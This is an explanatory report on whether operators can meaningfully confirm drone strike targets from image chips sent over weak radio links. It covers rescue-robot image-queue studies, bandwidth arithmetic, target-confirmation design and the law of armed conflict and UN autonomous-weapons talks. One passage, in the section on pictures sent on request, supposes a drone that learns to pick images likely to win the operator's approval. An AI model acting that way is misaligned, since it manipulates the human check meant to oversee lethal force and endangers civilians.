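Unlike an operator with a single image chip, people using the queue could open other pictures taken nearby to get a better view of a victim, and they could still select a robot and watch its live video.

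### Boxes around suspected victims

Brooks, Scerri and colleagues, in *Asynchronous Control with ATR for Large Robot Teams*, added a simple detector to the queue. ATR stands for automatic target recognition. The software looked for the colours of the victims' clothes and skin and gave each frame a victim score between 0.1 and 1. It multiplied this by the frame's value for new floor, which it had also scaled to run from 0 to 1:

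priority = victim score × value for new floor

A frame with a victim score of 0.9 and a floor value of 0.2 has a priority of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so it comes before a frame with a full view of an unexplored room but no suspected victim, which has a priority of 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.

The victim score never fell below 0.1, so a picture with no suspected victim moved down the queue but could still reach the operator, who might then spot someone the detector had missed. If a drone sends only its detections, the operator never sees those pictures.

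Thirty people used both live video and the queue, again with 12 robots. In the queue, one group saw a box around each suspected victim and the other saw the same kind of picture without boxes. The colour matching worked unrealistically well on simulated pictures, so the researchers added mistakes. When a frame's victim score was below 0.3, the software had a 20 per cent chance of drawing a box in a random place.

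Across both groups, people missed an average of 8.67 victims with video and 7.17 with the queue. They found 51 per cent of the filmed victims with video and 55 per cent with the queue, about the same gain as in the first study. They took manual control of a robot 16 times per session with video but less than once with the queue, so they seem to have relied almost entirely on the stills.

The group with boxes made 52.9 per cent more false marks than the group without them, reported a higher workload and did not find more victims. Brooks and colleagues had expected the boxes to reduce workload and improve performance. They think people spent considerable effort separating false boxes from accurate ones.

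This looks like anchoring, but some of the extra marks were repeats. People who saw boxes often marked the same victim two or three times, and the researchers counted each repeat as false. A frame of an already marked victim could return to the queue because its high victim score made up for how little new floor it showed.

The ranking worked the same way for both groups, so repeated pictures alone can't explain why the group with boxes did worse. The boxes may have led some people to mistake a victim they had already seen, shown from a new angle, for a new one, or to mark an empty patch of floor. Brooks and colleagues do not give separate counts for these two errors, so the 52.9 per cent does not measure how often people believed a wrong box.

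Both mistakes would matter in target confirmation. An operator could mistake three chips of one truck, taken from different sides, for three trucks. The operator might also approve another attack on a vehicle that was already burning and kill people who had come to help. The ground station could reduce this risk by grouping chips from the same track, provided the onboard tracker had not lost the truck and started a new track. Brooks and colleagues suggest that the software should account for what the operator has already marked, but a drone on a weak link would need that information sent to it.

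### Stills from the air

The last experiment in the series used simulated drones and a display called SUAVE, which lays frames from the drones' video over a three-dimensional map of the terrain (Abedin, Lewis and colleagues, *SUAVE*, 2011). The operator can fly through the map or look down on it as if it were a model.

Twelve people searched with 11 drones, once with SUAVE and once with live video. They found almost the same number of targets both ways when any mark within 100 metres counted. When marks had to be within 50 metres, they did significantly better with SUAVE, probably because the pictures were already in the right place on the map. Each person then used SUAVE with 22 drones and did no better than with 11, although the extra drones should have provided sharper or more recent pictures and everyone had had more practice.

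A map built from frames taken at different times could mislead an operator about anything that moves. A man walking along a road might appear in two neighbouring patches, or in neither. Lewis, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an operator using their displays sees more of the area but doesn't know how the pictures relate to one another in time.

Skirlo, Matthews and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of relative effectiveness of video with serial visual presentation*, tested how well people found military targets in a forest. People viewed the ground either as moving video or as a series of stills, each of which stayed on the screen until the next replaced it. The stills changed often enough to cover the ground as quickly as the video did. People found a larger share of the targets with the stills. An earlier experiment, in which the targets were people lost in a forest, had the same result,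 but in that experiment the stills also led to more false identifications.

Skirlo and colleagues explain how little a still need lose in this task. A piece of ground typically takes five seconds to cross the camera's view, during which a video at 30 frames a second shows it

5 × 30 = 150 times.

If the target doesn't move, one still contains nearly the same information for the search as all 150 frames. Sending one still would reduce the radio capacity needed by much less than 150-fold, because compressed video does not send every frame in full. The stills covered all the ground in the video, whereas a drone sending image chips leaves out everything the detector did not flag.

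### Forward Observer

Participants in the Pittsburgh experiments were beginners with about 20 minutes of practice. In *Enhancing UAS Sensor Operators' Performance in Constrained Network Environments*, Purman, Dever and colleagues (2023) tested experienced sensor operators, the people who work a drone's cameras. Their system, Forward Observer, is similar in design to a detection report. Software on the drone detects and labels objects, produces compressed image files that summarise events in the video, and sets the order for sending them.

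The operators carried out a reconnaissance task under three conditions. In one, they had immediate access to the image summaries. In another, the summaries arrived over a limited link. The third used the same kind of link, but Forward Observer's software prioritized what to send first. Comparing the two limited-link conditions shows whether that prioritization helps the operator.

Operators used their time more efficiently with Forward Observer and needed significantly less data. Their confidence generally rose after about six minutes. These results are useful for reconnaissance over a poor link, but no condition used live video, so the experiment can't show whether the summaries can adequately replace it.

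The published findings cover time, data and confidence, but not accuracy. Confidence is a poor substitute for accuracy, since Holbrook and colleagues' participants became more confident when a robot agreed with them at random. An operator who sees only the pictures that software selects as important could likewise become surer of a mistaken view, because they may never see evidence against it. Purman and colleagues all worked for the company Soar Technology, so a test by an armed force or university would be valuable, especially one that counted wrong answers.

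In some attacks, six minutes is also a long time to wait for confidence, because the operator's first picture would be out of date by then.

### Comparisons from 2026

Researchers have also begun to compare short messages with low-rate video by asking an AI model questions about the scene. *Semantics First, Pixels Later* describes such a test on 27 drone recordings, with no human operators taking part. The model answered either from a stream of event messages that software could produce on the drone or from video compressed to various data rates. For the video, it received 16 evenly spaced frames from the period in question rather than continuous footage.

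| Evidence given to the model | Familiar question styles | New question styles |
|---|---|---|
| Event messages from a real detector | 66.4% | 61.4% |
| Video at about 100 kilobits per second | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| Neither messages nor video | 53.3% | 62.6% |
| Event messages with perfect detections | 75.1% | 73.7% |

The model answered better from the messages than from the video on question styles that the researchers had used during development. For new styles, which were the main test, *Semantics First, Pixels Later* (2026) reports no clear difference. The model did about as well with no evidence from the recording, presumably because it could often guess a likely answer. A system can therefore score over 60 per cent on such a test without learning anything about the particular scene.

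Perfect detections raised accuracy on the new styles by about 12 percentage points. Much of the loss therefore came from the detector's mistakes, which a faster link would not have corrected. In target confirmation, a person might catch some of these mistakes if the message included a picture, but the test does not show how many.

A larger comparison may come from DARPA's *Semantically-Aware ISR* (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), a call for proposals published in August 2026. DARPA wants software for small drones that sends at least 90 per cent less data than full video while keeping at least 85 per cent of the video's usefulness for the task. The assessment would include operators' scores and measures such as recall and how quickly the operator receives an alert. The main phase lasts 18 months, so the final demonstration cannot happen before 2028.

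DARPA's description of the problem explains why a few stills might fail such a test. The important evidence may be that a crowd disperses unusually fast, or that a vehicle stops where vehicles normally don't. A detector could correctly label everyone in the crowd in every frame without recording that they had started to run.

A system could also score 85 per cent overall while missing every event that involves people. If a test contained 90 important events involving vehicles and 10 involving people walking up to them, a system that reported 85 of the vehicle events and none of the others would score 85 per cent on a simple count. For target confirmation, testers would need a separate score for civilians. DARPA excludes weapon release and lethal engagement from this work, so the project is not meant to show whether its messages are good enough for approving an attack.

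### Finding a victim and confirming a target

In the image-queue studies, people using the queue probably made fewer mistakes because they could work at their own pace. With twelve live videos, a victim could appear in one window and disappear while the operator was marking someone in another. A still stayed available until the operator had time to look at it. People using the queue also didn't have to stop a robot to work out where a victim was.

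But an operator confirming one target only has to watch one place. All five experiments in the table used at least four robots. In the two that tested four, people did somewhat better with video in one and slightly worse in the other. Skirlo and colleagues found an advantage for stills with a single view, but their video kept moving over the ground. An operator with live video of a suspected launcher can keep the camera on it and watch for as long as the situation allows.

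The victims also lay still, and Wang, Kolling and colleagues warn that moving targets would need more sophisticated methods. Moving targets are a central problem in target confirmation. A still may be enough for noticing a person but much less useful than video for working out who they are, as in Boettcher and colleagues' test with actors.

In the rescue experiments, every person in the building was a victim, so the operator only had to recognise a human shape. An operator confirming a target also has to determine whether the person is a fighter, whether they are surrendering and who is standing nearby.

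Mistakes also have very different consequences in a rescue and in an attack. With the image queue, about one mark in ten was false. A rescue team might accept that, because a false mark only sends someone to an empty room. If one approved attack in ten struck the wrong object, the operators' lower workload would hardly make up for the harm.

The queue also gave priority to wide views, while a detector crops tightly around one object. Whole frames would take longer to send than crops. If each frame took 30 kilobytes, the hundred best would take 8 minutes over DARPA's CODE link of 50 kilobits per second and about 42 minutes at 9,600 bits per second. In the experiment, the software could also choose from every frame the twelve robots had recorded. Drones on weak links would have to choose on board, without knowing everything the others had filmed.

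Wang, Kolling and colleagues suggest that pictures could go to whichever operator is free, as in a call centre. This could work well for finding victims, since anyone can recognise a person on the floor. In target confirmation, the next free operator might not know that the truck in the picture had delivered bread to the same street an hour earlier. Lewis, Wang and colleagues describe the call-centre approach as untested even for rescue.

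A direct test of target confirmation would use recordings in which the researchers knew what every object was. Some operators would see live video, and others would see detection reports from the same moments. The recordings would need to include civilians who resemble fighters, people walking into the danger area after the drone took the picture, and some wrong labels. Researchers would count wrong approvals and overlooked civilians separately from correctly confirmed targets. They could also give a third group the image chips without labels, to separate the effect of losing the video from the effect of seeing the machine's classification.

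## Sending more context over the same narrow link

A link too slow for live video can usually carry more than a single tightly cropped picture. The drone could send a wider crop, a rough view of the whole street or several frames in a row. It could also photograph the object again from another side. Each option restores part of what live video would have shown but takes radio capacity, time or both.

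The transmission figures in this comparison assume 2.1 bits per pixel, a ground sample distance of 10 centimetres, and links of 9,600 or 50,000 bits per second. The figure of 2.1 bits per pixel comes from Venkat and Anjali's person-detection study, where a chip 192 pixels square took about 77 kilobits. Real pictures vary, and one of a street market takes more bits than one of bare sand.

### A wider crop

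The simplest change is to cut a larger piece out of the same frame. It can show a queue across the road or a second vehicle behind the first, and it helps the operator recognise the object itself. But a crop twice as wide has four times as many pixels:

| Crop | Ground shown | Size | At 9,600 bit/s | At 50,000 bit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 × 192 pixels | 19 m square | 77 kbit | 8 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
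| 384 × 384 pixels | 38 m square | 310 kbit | 32 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 1,000 × 1,000 pixels | 100 m square | 2,100 kbit | 3.6 minutes | 42 seconds |

The largest crop shows everyone in the open within 50 metres of the target. On the slower link, it would arrive so late that a person on foot could have walked 300 metres since it was taken.

The drone can lower the picture's resolution to save bits, but people disappear first. At 15 centimetres per pixel, the operator has only about an even chance of noticing a person from above, according to Johnson's rule. Even the widest crop doesn't show movement or anyone under a roof.

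### A coarse scene around a sharp chip

The drone can also send the object in full detail and everything else in less. The Dutch CAVIAR project built such a system for a camera that takes 65-megapixel pictures 35 times a second. *Onboard ROI selection for aerial surveillance* (Boehrer, Gabriel and colleagues, 2020) describes how software on the drone finds objects of interest and sends those regions at the original resolution and frame rate, along with a shrunken background to give the operator context. This is much like the radar clipping service of 1996, but with video.

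Boehrer and colleagues report sending considerably less data while keeping all the important video at high quality. But what counts as important depends on the detector, and detectors small enough to run on a drone still miss a lot. *Drone-based monitoring on the edge using a high-resolution payload* (2024) describes one meant for 100-megapixel drone pictures. Its mean average precision, a measure that combines finding objects with avoiding false alarms, was 0.32, where 1 is perfect. A person the detector misses appears only in the background. If the software shrank the background eightfold in each direction, someone 20 pixels tall would be 2.5 pixels tall.

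As in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, surroundings help people name an object mainly when the object itself is hard to see. In *From Appearance to Context-Based Recognition*, Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2008) found that surroundings raised accuracy from 66 to 89 per cent in photographs 32 pixels along the longer side, but only from 96 to 98 per cent in photographs about ten times as large. Surroundings therefore give an operator with a sharp chip little help in naming a truck, but they do show whether it is parked at a depot or a school.

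People also named 67 per cent of the objects in the tiny photographs using only the surroundings and a rough outline. Such guesses can go wrong because the same blurred shape can look like a bottle, a phone, a person, a shoe or a car, depending on the scene around it (*Researchers develop new image-recognition software*, 2008).

*Semantics First, Pixels Later* reports a test of an AI model on drone video in which software had blurred the background and kept the detected objects sharp. At about 100 kilobits per second, the model answered 2.2 percentage points fewer questions correctly than with ordinary compressed video. It was better at recognising that an event had happened (74 per cent, up from 66) but worse at recognising that nothing had (53 per cent, down from 60). It is not known whether this format also makes people too ready to see an event.

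### Low-rate video with sharp stills

If the link can carry poor video, the drone can add sharp stills of selected objects. Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *Hybrid Visual Telemetry for Bandwidth-Constrained Robotic Vision*, divide the available capacity between the two:

video rate + stills rate ≤ total rate

The software cuts the stills from the original camera frames, so they contain detail that the video compression has removed. To choose among them, Trukhina and Vashkelis propose a score:

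score = (0.5 × uncertainty + 0.3 × smallness + 0.2 × novelty) ÷ cost in bits

Uncertainty is high when the software is unsure about the object, smallness is high when the object has few pixels, and novelty is high when the object is new or has had no recent still. The drone sends the highest-scoring still if the score passes a threshold and the still fits the remaining budget.

Suppose a small, newly seen vehicle has an uncertainty of 0.8, a smallness of 0.9 and a novelty of 1. The numerator is 0.40 + 0.27 + 0.20 = 0.87. If a tight crop takes 1 unit of data, its score is 0.87. A crop twice as wide takes about 4 units, so its score is only 0.22. The tight crop will always score higher because the formula has no term for showing who is nearby. The formula also gives low priority to an object that the software has labelled wrongly but confidently. For target confirmation, the score would need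 a term for unseen ground near the target.

The pilot test used a strict and a balanced selection rule, and the paper does not say how closely either follows the formula. Both added stills to a video stream of 0.801 megabits per second:

| | Strict rule | Balanced rule |
|---|---|---|
| Stills sent | 59 | 110 |
| Average size | 1,364 bytes | 1,540 bytes |
| Share of all traffic | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| Classifier's confidence on crops from the video | 0.159 | 0.149 |
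| Classifier's confidence on the stills | 0.154 | 0.166 |

The strict rule therefore slightly lowered the average confidence, and the balanced rule slightly raised it. Neither change means much, because the classifier was trained on everyday photographs and gave low confidence scores to nearly everything in the aerial images. The pilot study also covered only one video sequence, had no trusted labels for checking the classifier's answers, and had no human participants.

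The pilot also used more bandwidth than planned. The plan was to cut the video to 0.65 megabits per second and use the other 0.15 for stills, but the pilot sent the stills on top of the full video. The results therefore can't show whether an operator would be better off with worse video and more stills.

The traffic shares may also be too low. The software chose the stills from 60 frames, made up of every fifth frame of the video. At the stated 15 frames per second, those 60 frames span 20 seconds, so 59 stills would be about three a second, while the paper gives 1.1. At three a second, the shares would be about 4 and 8 per cent. That would still be little traffic for a link that can carry the video, but DARPA's limit for its CODE drones was a sixteenth of this video rate.

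### A few frames, or a few seconds of video

Several small pictures taken in sequence can show what a single sharp one can't. In *What can human minimal videos tell us about dynamic recognition models?*, Ben-Yosef, Kreiman and Ullman (2021) extended Ullman and colleagues' experiment with image patches to clips of people rowing, mopping or playing the violin. The smallest clips that viewers could still recognise were loops of two frames, each about 20 by 20 pixels. On average, 71 per cent of viewers named both the object and the action. With either frame removed, the figure fell to 16 per cent, although the two frames looked almost the same.

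The way the researchers chose the clips exaggerates the drop, as it did with the patches, and the clips came from ordinary videos, not aerial footage. Even so, when the operator needs to know what someone is doing, a second small frame may help more than a sharper first one.

Frames sent every few seconds can show that a truck has stopped or that a man is walking towards it. They may miss a quick handover, and they can't show why anyone is there.

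A video burst fills the gaps between frames but takes far more data if it covers the whole view. Five seconds at Trukhina and Vashkelis's video rate come to 4 megabits, which would take 80 seconds to send on the faster link and seven minutes on the slower. At their stream's rate of about 0.058 bits per pixel, five seconds of video cropped to 192 by 192 pixels would come to about 160 kilobits, which would take 3 seconds to send on the faster link and 17 on the slower. The cropped video would show movement but little fine detail, and nothing outside the crop.

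Very low-rate video of the whole scene can arrive quickly and still be nearly useless. In *Semantics First, Pixels Later*, the newest frame over a 10-kilobit-per-second link was typically half a second old, but a detector could find only 2 per cent of the known objects in the pictures. It found 33 per cent at 100 kilobits per second and 52 per cent at 1 megabit per second. A person might find more than the detector, but video at 10 kilobits per second still gives an operator very little evidence that a street is empty.

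### Pictures on request

An operator looking at a chip often knows what is missing. If a truck's shadow suggests that someone is standing behind it, the operator could ask to see the ground behind the truck. The drone can keep its recent full frames in memory, so the operator could ask for another part of the same frame or the view from ten seconds earlier.

The request takes almost no capacity. In *Semantics First, Pixels Later*, an operator can change one setting in the drone's instructions with a 9-byte message, although the tests did not cover this feature. Sending back a new 77-kilobit chip takes longer, about 8 seconds on the slower link. The radio also has to work in both directions, which a jammer near the drone may prevent.

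Researchers have used a similar arrangement with ground robots. In *Balancing Efficiency and Coverage in Human-Robot Dialogue Collection* (2018), a "Commander" explores a building by giving a robot spoken instructions, and sees only a laser-scanned map, text replies and stills taken on request. Two people hidden from the Commander stand in for the robot's software. The set-up shows a person can work this way, but finding doors is much easier than deciding whether a truck is a lawful target.

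An operator also has to suspect something before requesting a picture, and won't ask to see the bakery queue without some reason to think there is one. The drone could help by offering pictures that might change the decision. *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (Jamieson, How and Girdhar, 2020) describes such a method for robots exploring places like the deep sea. The robot can send only a few of its pictures to a scientist, who answers whether each is interesting. For every unsent picture, the robot estimates how much knowing the answer would improve its choice of route, and it sends the picture with the largest expected gain. In some simulations, this method collected up to 17 per cent more of what the scientist wanted than the next-best method.

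In target confirmation, the same idea would rank a first view of the street above a third view of the truck. Jamieson and colleagues' robot learns what the scientist likes, however, and this would need careful design in a drone, because one that learned which pictures led to approval could end up choosing pictures that make approval more likely.

### A second look from another angle

A view from another angle can reveal a red cross on the side of a vehicle or a person under an awning, but the drone has to fly to a new position and send a second chip. A drone moving at 20 metres per second needs about 8 seconds to fly a quarter of a circle 100 metres from the target, and a fixed-wing drone or one low on battery may not be able to do so. *Active Visual Perception* (2025), a survey of systems that choose their own viewpoints, points out that flying lower or returning to a doubtful spot also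 leaves other areas unwatched.

Software can already plan such moves. *ScoutVLA* (2026) trains a drone to move to a better position when something blocks its first view. The drone in *SkySearcher* (2026) flies towards a suspected object and checks it again at each step. If the final check fails, the drone blacklists the location and avoids it afterwards. This saves time, but the drone would miss an object that the software had rejected by mistake.

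Like the operator's check on the detector, a second look catches only errors that the first does not share. In the earlier example, 67 per cent of the operator's approvals were right (8.1 real targets and 3.96 other objects). Suppose the operator now needs a second chip and again accepts 90 per cent of the real targets. If the operator accepts only 20 per cent of the remaining wrong objects, the result is

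7.29 ÷ (7.29 + 0.79) = 90 per cent.

But if the wrong objects are farm machines that resemble launchers from every side, the operator may accept 70 per cent of them again:

7.29 ÷ (7.29 + 2.77) = 72 per cent.

In simulated searches reported in *AeroBelief* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a drone that stopped at its first positive detection wrongly confirmed a target in 30.4 per cent of 4,320 searches. Requiring two positive detections and a calculated probability of at least 95 per cent that the target was in view reduced this to 0.67 per cent, but raised the average number of observations from 17.8 to 25.6.

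Those false alarms were random, so a second look usually exposed them. In another test, Li and colleagues forced the first eight observations to be positive in 128 searches where no target existed, and the drone falsely confirmed a target in 57 of them. An added check for a faulty detector prevented all 57 errors, but it also reduced the number of real targets confirmed in ordinary searches from 1,230 to 1,131 out of 1,728. Eight pictures of the same haystack from the same side are much more like this test than the one with random false alarms.

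### A fresh picture just before the decision

The scene may change while an operator studies a chip and consults someone. When otherwise ready to approve, the operator can request a new picture, which can show that the truck has left or that a bus has pulled up. It can be less sharp than the first because the operator already knows what the object looks like. A frame of 96 by 96 pixels is about 19 kilobits and takes about 2 seconds to send on the slower link.

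The software also has to avoid sending old pictures first. In *Semantics First, Pixels Later*, video over a 1-kilobit link was typically 20 seconds old with ordinary settings and 5.9 seconds old with settings meant for live use. The paper's transmission software replaces a full picture waiting to be sent when a newer one is ready. It also cuts large messages into pieces of about 260 bytes, so an urgent message can go out between them. On a link of 9,600 bits per second, a warning that people have approached the target would wait at most about a fifth of a second, instead of 8 seconds for a whole chip to be sent.

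An image taken before launch can't show who enters the target area while the weapon is in flight. Sending more images during the flight helps only if the operator can still divert the weapon.

### What 100 kilobits can buy

Suppose the drone can send 100 kilobits before the operator has to decide. That takes about 10 seconds on the slower link and 2 seconds on the faster one. The label, score, position and time use 2 kilobits, leaving 98 for pictures. The camera's frame is 1,280 by 720 pixels and covers 128 by 72 metres, with a seven-metre truck in the middle.

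| | One sharp chip | Chip and coarse scene | Five small frames over ten seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 216 × 216 pixels | 176 × 176 pixels, plus the whole frame at 160 × 90 | 96 × 96 pixels, 2.5 seconds apart |
| Total picture size | 98 kbit | 95 kbit | 97 kbit |
| Ground shown | 22 m square | 18 m square, plus 128 × 72 m | 19 m square |
| Ground per pixel | 10 cm | 10 cm and 80 cm | 20 cm |
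| What is the object? | Good view | Equally sharp, with less margin | Much less detail |
| Is it a military target? | Visible weapons or markings | Also the kind of place it is in | Also some of what people are doing |
| Who else is close? | Some people in the open, within about 7 m of the truck's ends | Same, within about 5 m; farther out, buildings and vehicles but not people | Some people within about 6 m, mainly if they move |
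| Is the picture still true? | No help | No help | Shows changes during the ten seconds |

By Johnson's rule, the operator would have about a 91 per cent chance of identifying the model of a 2.3-metre-wide truck from the sharp chip, and about 41 per cent from one of the small frames. The chance of recognising it as a truck falls much less, from 99 to 79 per cent. If the operator already knows what the vehicle is, the five frames are probably the best use of the budget.

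The small frames are also more recent when they arrive over the slower link. The single chip takes 10 seconds to send, so it is at least 10 seconds old when the operator first sees it, while the last small frame takes 2 seconds. On the faster link, the single chip arrives after 2 seconds, but the full sequence takes 10 seconds.

The coarse scene is better than either for showing that the truck is outside a hospital, but it cannot be used to find people, who are smaller than one of its pixels. Sending the whole frame at 15 centimetres per pixel would take about 860 kilobits, nearly nine times the budget.

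The picture sizes are the weakest assumption. Fixed tables can take up much of the space in very small JPEG files, so the five frames might need lower quality than calculated. On the other hand, Venkat and Anjali's complete report with a chip took only 23.5 kilobits, so four would fit. If better compression halved the bits per pixel, the coarse scene could improve to 40 centimetres per pixel, but a person would still measure less than one pixel from chest to back.

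No mixture lets the operator answer all four questions well. A sensible design would have the drone send a moderately sharp chip first, then whatever would best resolve the operator's largest remaining doubt. That may be a closer view of the vehicle in an open field, but in a town it will usually be a view of the people around the vehicle.

### When nothing more gets through

Sometimes the link fails after the first chip arrives. The operator then has only one increasingly outdated image, and must either withhold approval or decide using what has already arrived. Changing how the screen shows the label may reduce its influence on the operator, but it doesn't provide more evidence about the target.

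One way to think about the choice is to ask how sure the operator must be. If a wrongful attack is h times as bad as losing a real target, attacking does less expected harm than waiting only when the chance of being right exceeds

h ÷ (h + 1).

If a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as failing to attack a valid target, the operator needs to be more than 90 per cent sure before approving an attack. That threshold depends on how serious each mistake is, so a bad link does not justify lowering it, even though it makes the operator less sure.

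If a launcher is about to fire on a town, losing it would be much worse, so h is smaller and the operator might reasonably act on weaker evidence. The rule simplifies a great deal, since a correctly identified launcher may still have a family beside it, and nobody can put an exact number on their lives.

Other information about a target can make up for a poor image. A fuzzy chip of a tank on open ground may be enough if another sensor tracked a tank at that position a minute ago, but the same chip from a village is not enough if there is no other information. Ambulances and fleeing families use the same roads as military vehicles near the front, so a bad link does not show that a target is genuine. A commander may be tempted to think it does, because jamming is often heaviest near the front, where military vehicles are common.

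Without approval, the drone can still keep watching, climb until it regains the link, or pass the position to another aircraft. It should also report when it can't judge something. *Semantics First, Pixels Later* includes a "withheld" message with a reason code, so that the operator can distinguish "nothing happened" from "could not tell". If the drone's view of a street is blocked, a message of a few bytes would keep the operator from assuming that nobody is there because the drone reported no people.

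The rules must also specify what the drone does if it receives no reply. If it treats silence as approval, the same jamming that hid the street from the operator could also block the operator's refusal, and the drone would attack anyway. If it treats silence as refusal, some real targets will escape, and a one-way drone may be lost without hitting anything. The drone's cost is a poor reason to attack, but a crew watching its battery run down may still feel pressure to do so.

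## Whether approving a detection report counts as human control

When a drone fires only after an operator approves a detection report, a person has taken part in the decision, but it is less clear that the person controlled the attack. An operator who would call off a strike on seeing a child can't do so if the child is standing outside the cropped image. The law of armed conflict, US policy and the UN talks on autonomous weapons all rely on human judgement, but they give very little guidance on what evidence the person approving an attack needs.

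### The duty to verify

The main treaty is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 requires the warring parties to distinguish civilians from combatants at all times and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 50, an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat them as one. Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in the fighting. It also forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

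The precautions in Article 57 require those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

These duties cover all four questions of target confirmation. Verification concerns what the object is and whether it is a military target. Judging whether harm would be excessive requires an estimate of who else is nearby, and the duty to cancel matters when the picture is no longer accurate.

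No article of the Protocol sets a percentage of certainty. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule on doubt applies only to substantial doubt that remains after a commander has assessed the available information. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but since 2023 the Pentagon has told commanders in its law of war manual to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

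### What is feasible on a bad link

The Protocol doesn't define "feasible". A 1980 treaty on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable or practically possible given the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. Britain and several other countries read Article 57 the same way.

The law therefore can't require video over a link that carries only chips, but one chip may not be enough. Suppose an operator has a chip of a truck in a village and a link of 9,600 bits per second. If the truck is likely to stay for two minutes, the drone has time to send its whole frame at 15 centimetres per pixel, which takes about 90 seconds. Approving the attack at once would be hard to reconcile with doing everything feasible. If the vehicle is instead a launcher that will fire in 20 seconds, the drone can send only about two more chips, and the operator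 needn't wait for the full frame, which can't arrive in time.

The attacker may also have ways to check the target that don't depend on this link, such as asking troops nearby or sending a second drone. When commanders who expect jamming choose a drone that can send only chips, they decide in advance how much they will be able to check. Article 57 covers that choice too, because it applies to the means of attack.

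Sometimes the operator can learn nothing more and still doesn't know whether the man beside the truck is a civilian. Article 50 then requires the operator to treat him as one, even though the attacker only has to make the checks that are "feasible".

The duty to cancel is harder to apply. If the operator receives no picture after approving the attack, they cannot learn from the drone that it should be cancelled. On a narrow reading, the operator breaks no rule by letting the attack continue. But Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and an attacker who chose to receive no picture would find it hard to claim they were taking that care.

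### US policy

The US Defense Department issued a directive on autonomy in weapon systems in 2012 and revised it in 2023. In *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, Enemark (2025) quotes its central requirement that a weapon's design must let the people using it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. He takes "appropriate" to mean that not just any human involvement will do, and that the right amount varies with the situation. British policy similarly calls for "context-appropriate human involvement".

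The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected, even if software found them and pointed them out. A drone that waits for someone to approve each detection report would normally fit that description, whatever the quality of the picture, so it would not need the senior review that the Pentagon requires for many autonomous weapons.

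US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 asks for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand. Such an interface helps an operator read a confidence score correctly, but it can still show an image chip too small to reveal people near the target. The 2012 version also required that semi-autonomous weapons on drones not select new targets by themselves if communications were degraded or lost.

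A US-led declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, explicitly mentions people who approve the use of these systems. According to Kahn and colleagues, it urges states to train these people to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Training can teach an operator that image chips leave out bystanders, but not whether a bystander is present in a particular case.

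### The UN talks

Countries negotiate on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. They decide by consensus, so any one country can block a text.

On 4 September 2026, the convention's group of government experts adopted a report containing elements of a possible agreement. Aurel Sari quotes the report's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The system must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

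Hours before the adoption, the chair stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose, according to a machine-generated United Nations transcript. A drone that can attack on its own would therefore count as autonomous even on a mission where an operator approves every target. The definition would probably exclude a drone that can't fire until an operator clicks to approve, however little that operator could see.

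The July 2024 draft would have covered that second drone if the approval was a mere formality, because it also applied to weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". The campaign group Article 36 (2024) supported this clause as a safeguard against loopholes. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), omits the clause.

The December draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, a human must assess the legal obligations, and states should limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. States should also provide understandable interfaces and do what they can to prevent automation bias. The draft sets no minimum for what a person must see before approving a target, such as how recent the picture is or how much ground it shows. The chair's summary of the adopted report, in the United Nations' *Seventh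 Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, mentions no such minimum either.

In the final week, much of the argument was about word order. The chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine-made transcript, Israel's delegate welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. Greece's delegate preferred the old phrase but could accept the new one because the text still made clear that humans exercise the control.

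On 21 November 2026, the convention's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Negotiators could still add a rule on what a person must see before approving a target. Russia would probably resist this, since its delegate said in September that each state should decide what form human control takes.

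### Approval as a formality

Bangladesh's delegate warned the experts in September that human involvement should not become "merely remote or procedural". Enemark argues that control is meaningful only if someone has time to check whether the software has correctly tagged a target as legitimate. People who are rushed or confused may feel they have no choice but to trust the machine, and he calls such trust forced and therefore false. He thinks this probably explains some incidents in which crews failed to override the Patriot air defence system when it misidentified friendly aircraft as enemies.

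When a chip is blurred, an operator may have to trust the detector even with plenty of time to decide. In the earlier example, the operator alone was right 60 per cent of the time and the detector 75 per cent, so the operator had good reason to accept every label. Doing so was not careless, but it meant that the human check caught none of the detector's errors.

If such an attack goes wrong, the operator is still the person who clicked "Yes". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) similarly says that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control.

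An inquiry has legal grounds to look beyond the operator. Article 57 also binds those who plan an attack, so a commander who sent a drone over a town knowing that it could send back only tightly cropped images shares the duty to verify the target. An inquiry could also examine who chose the detector's threshold and its list of categories.

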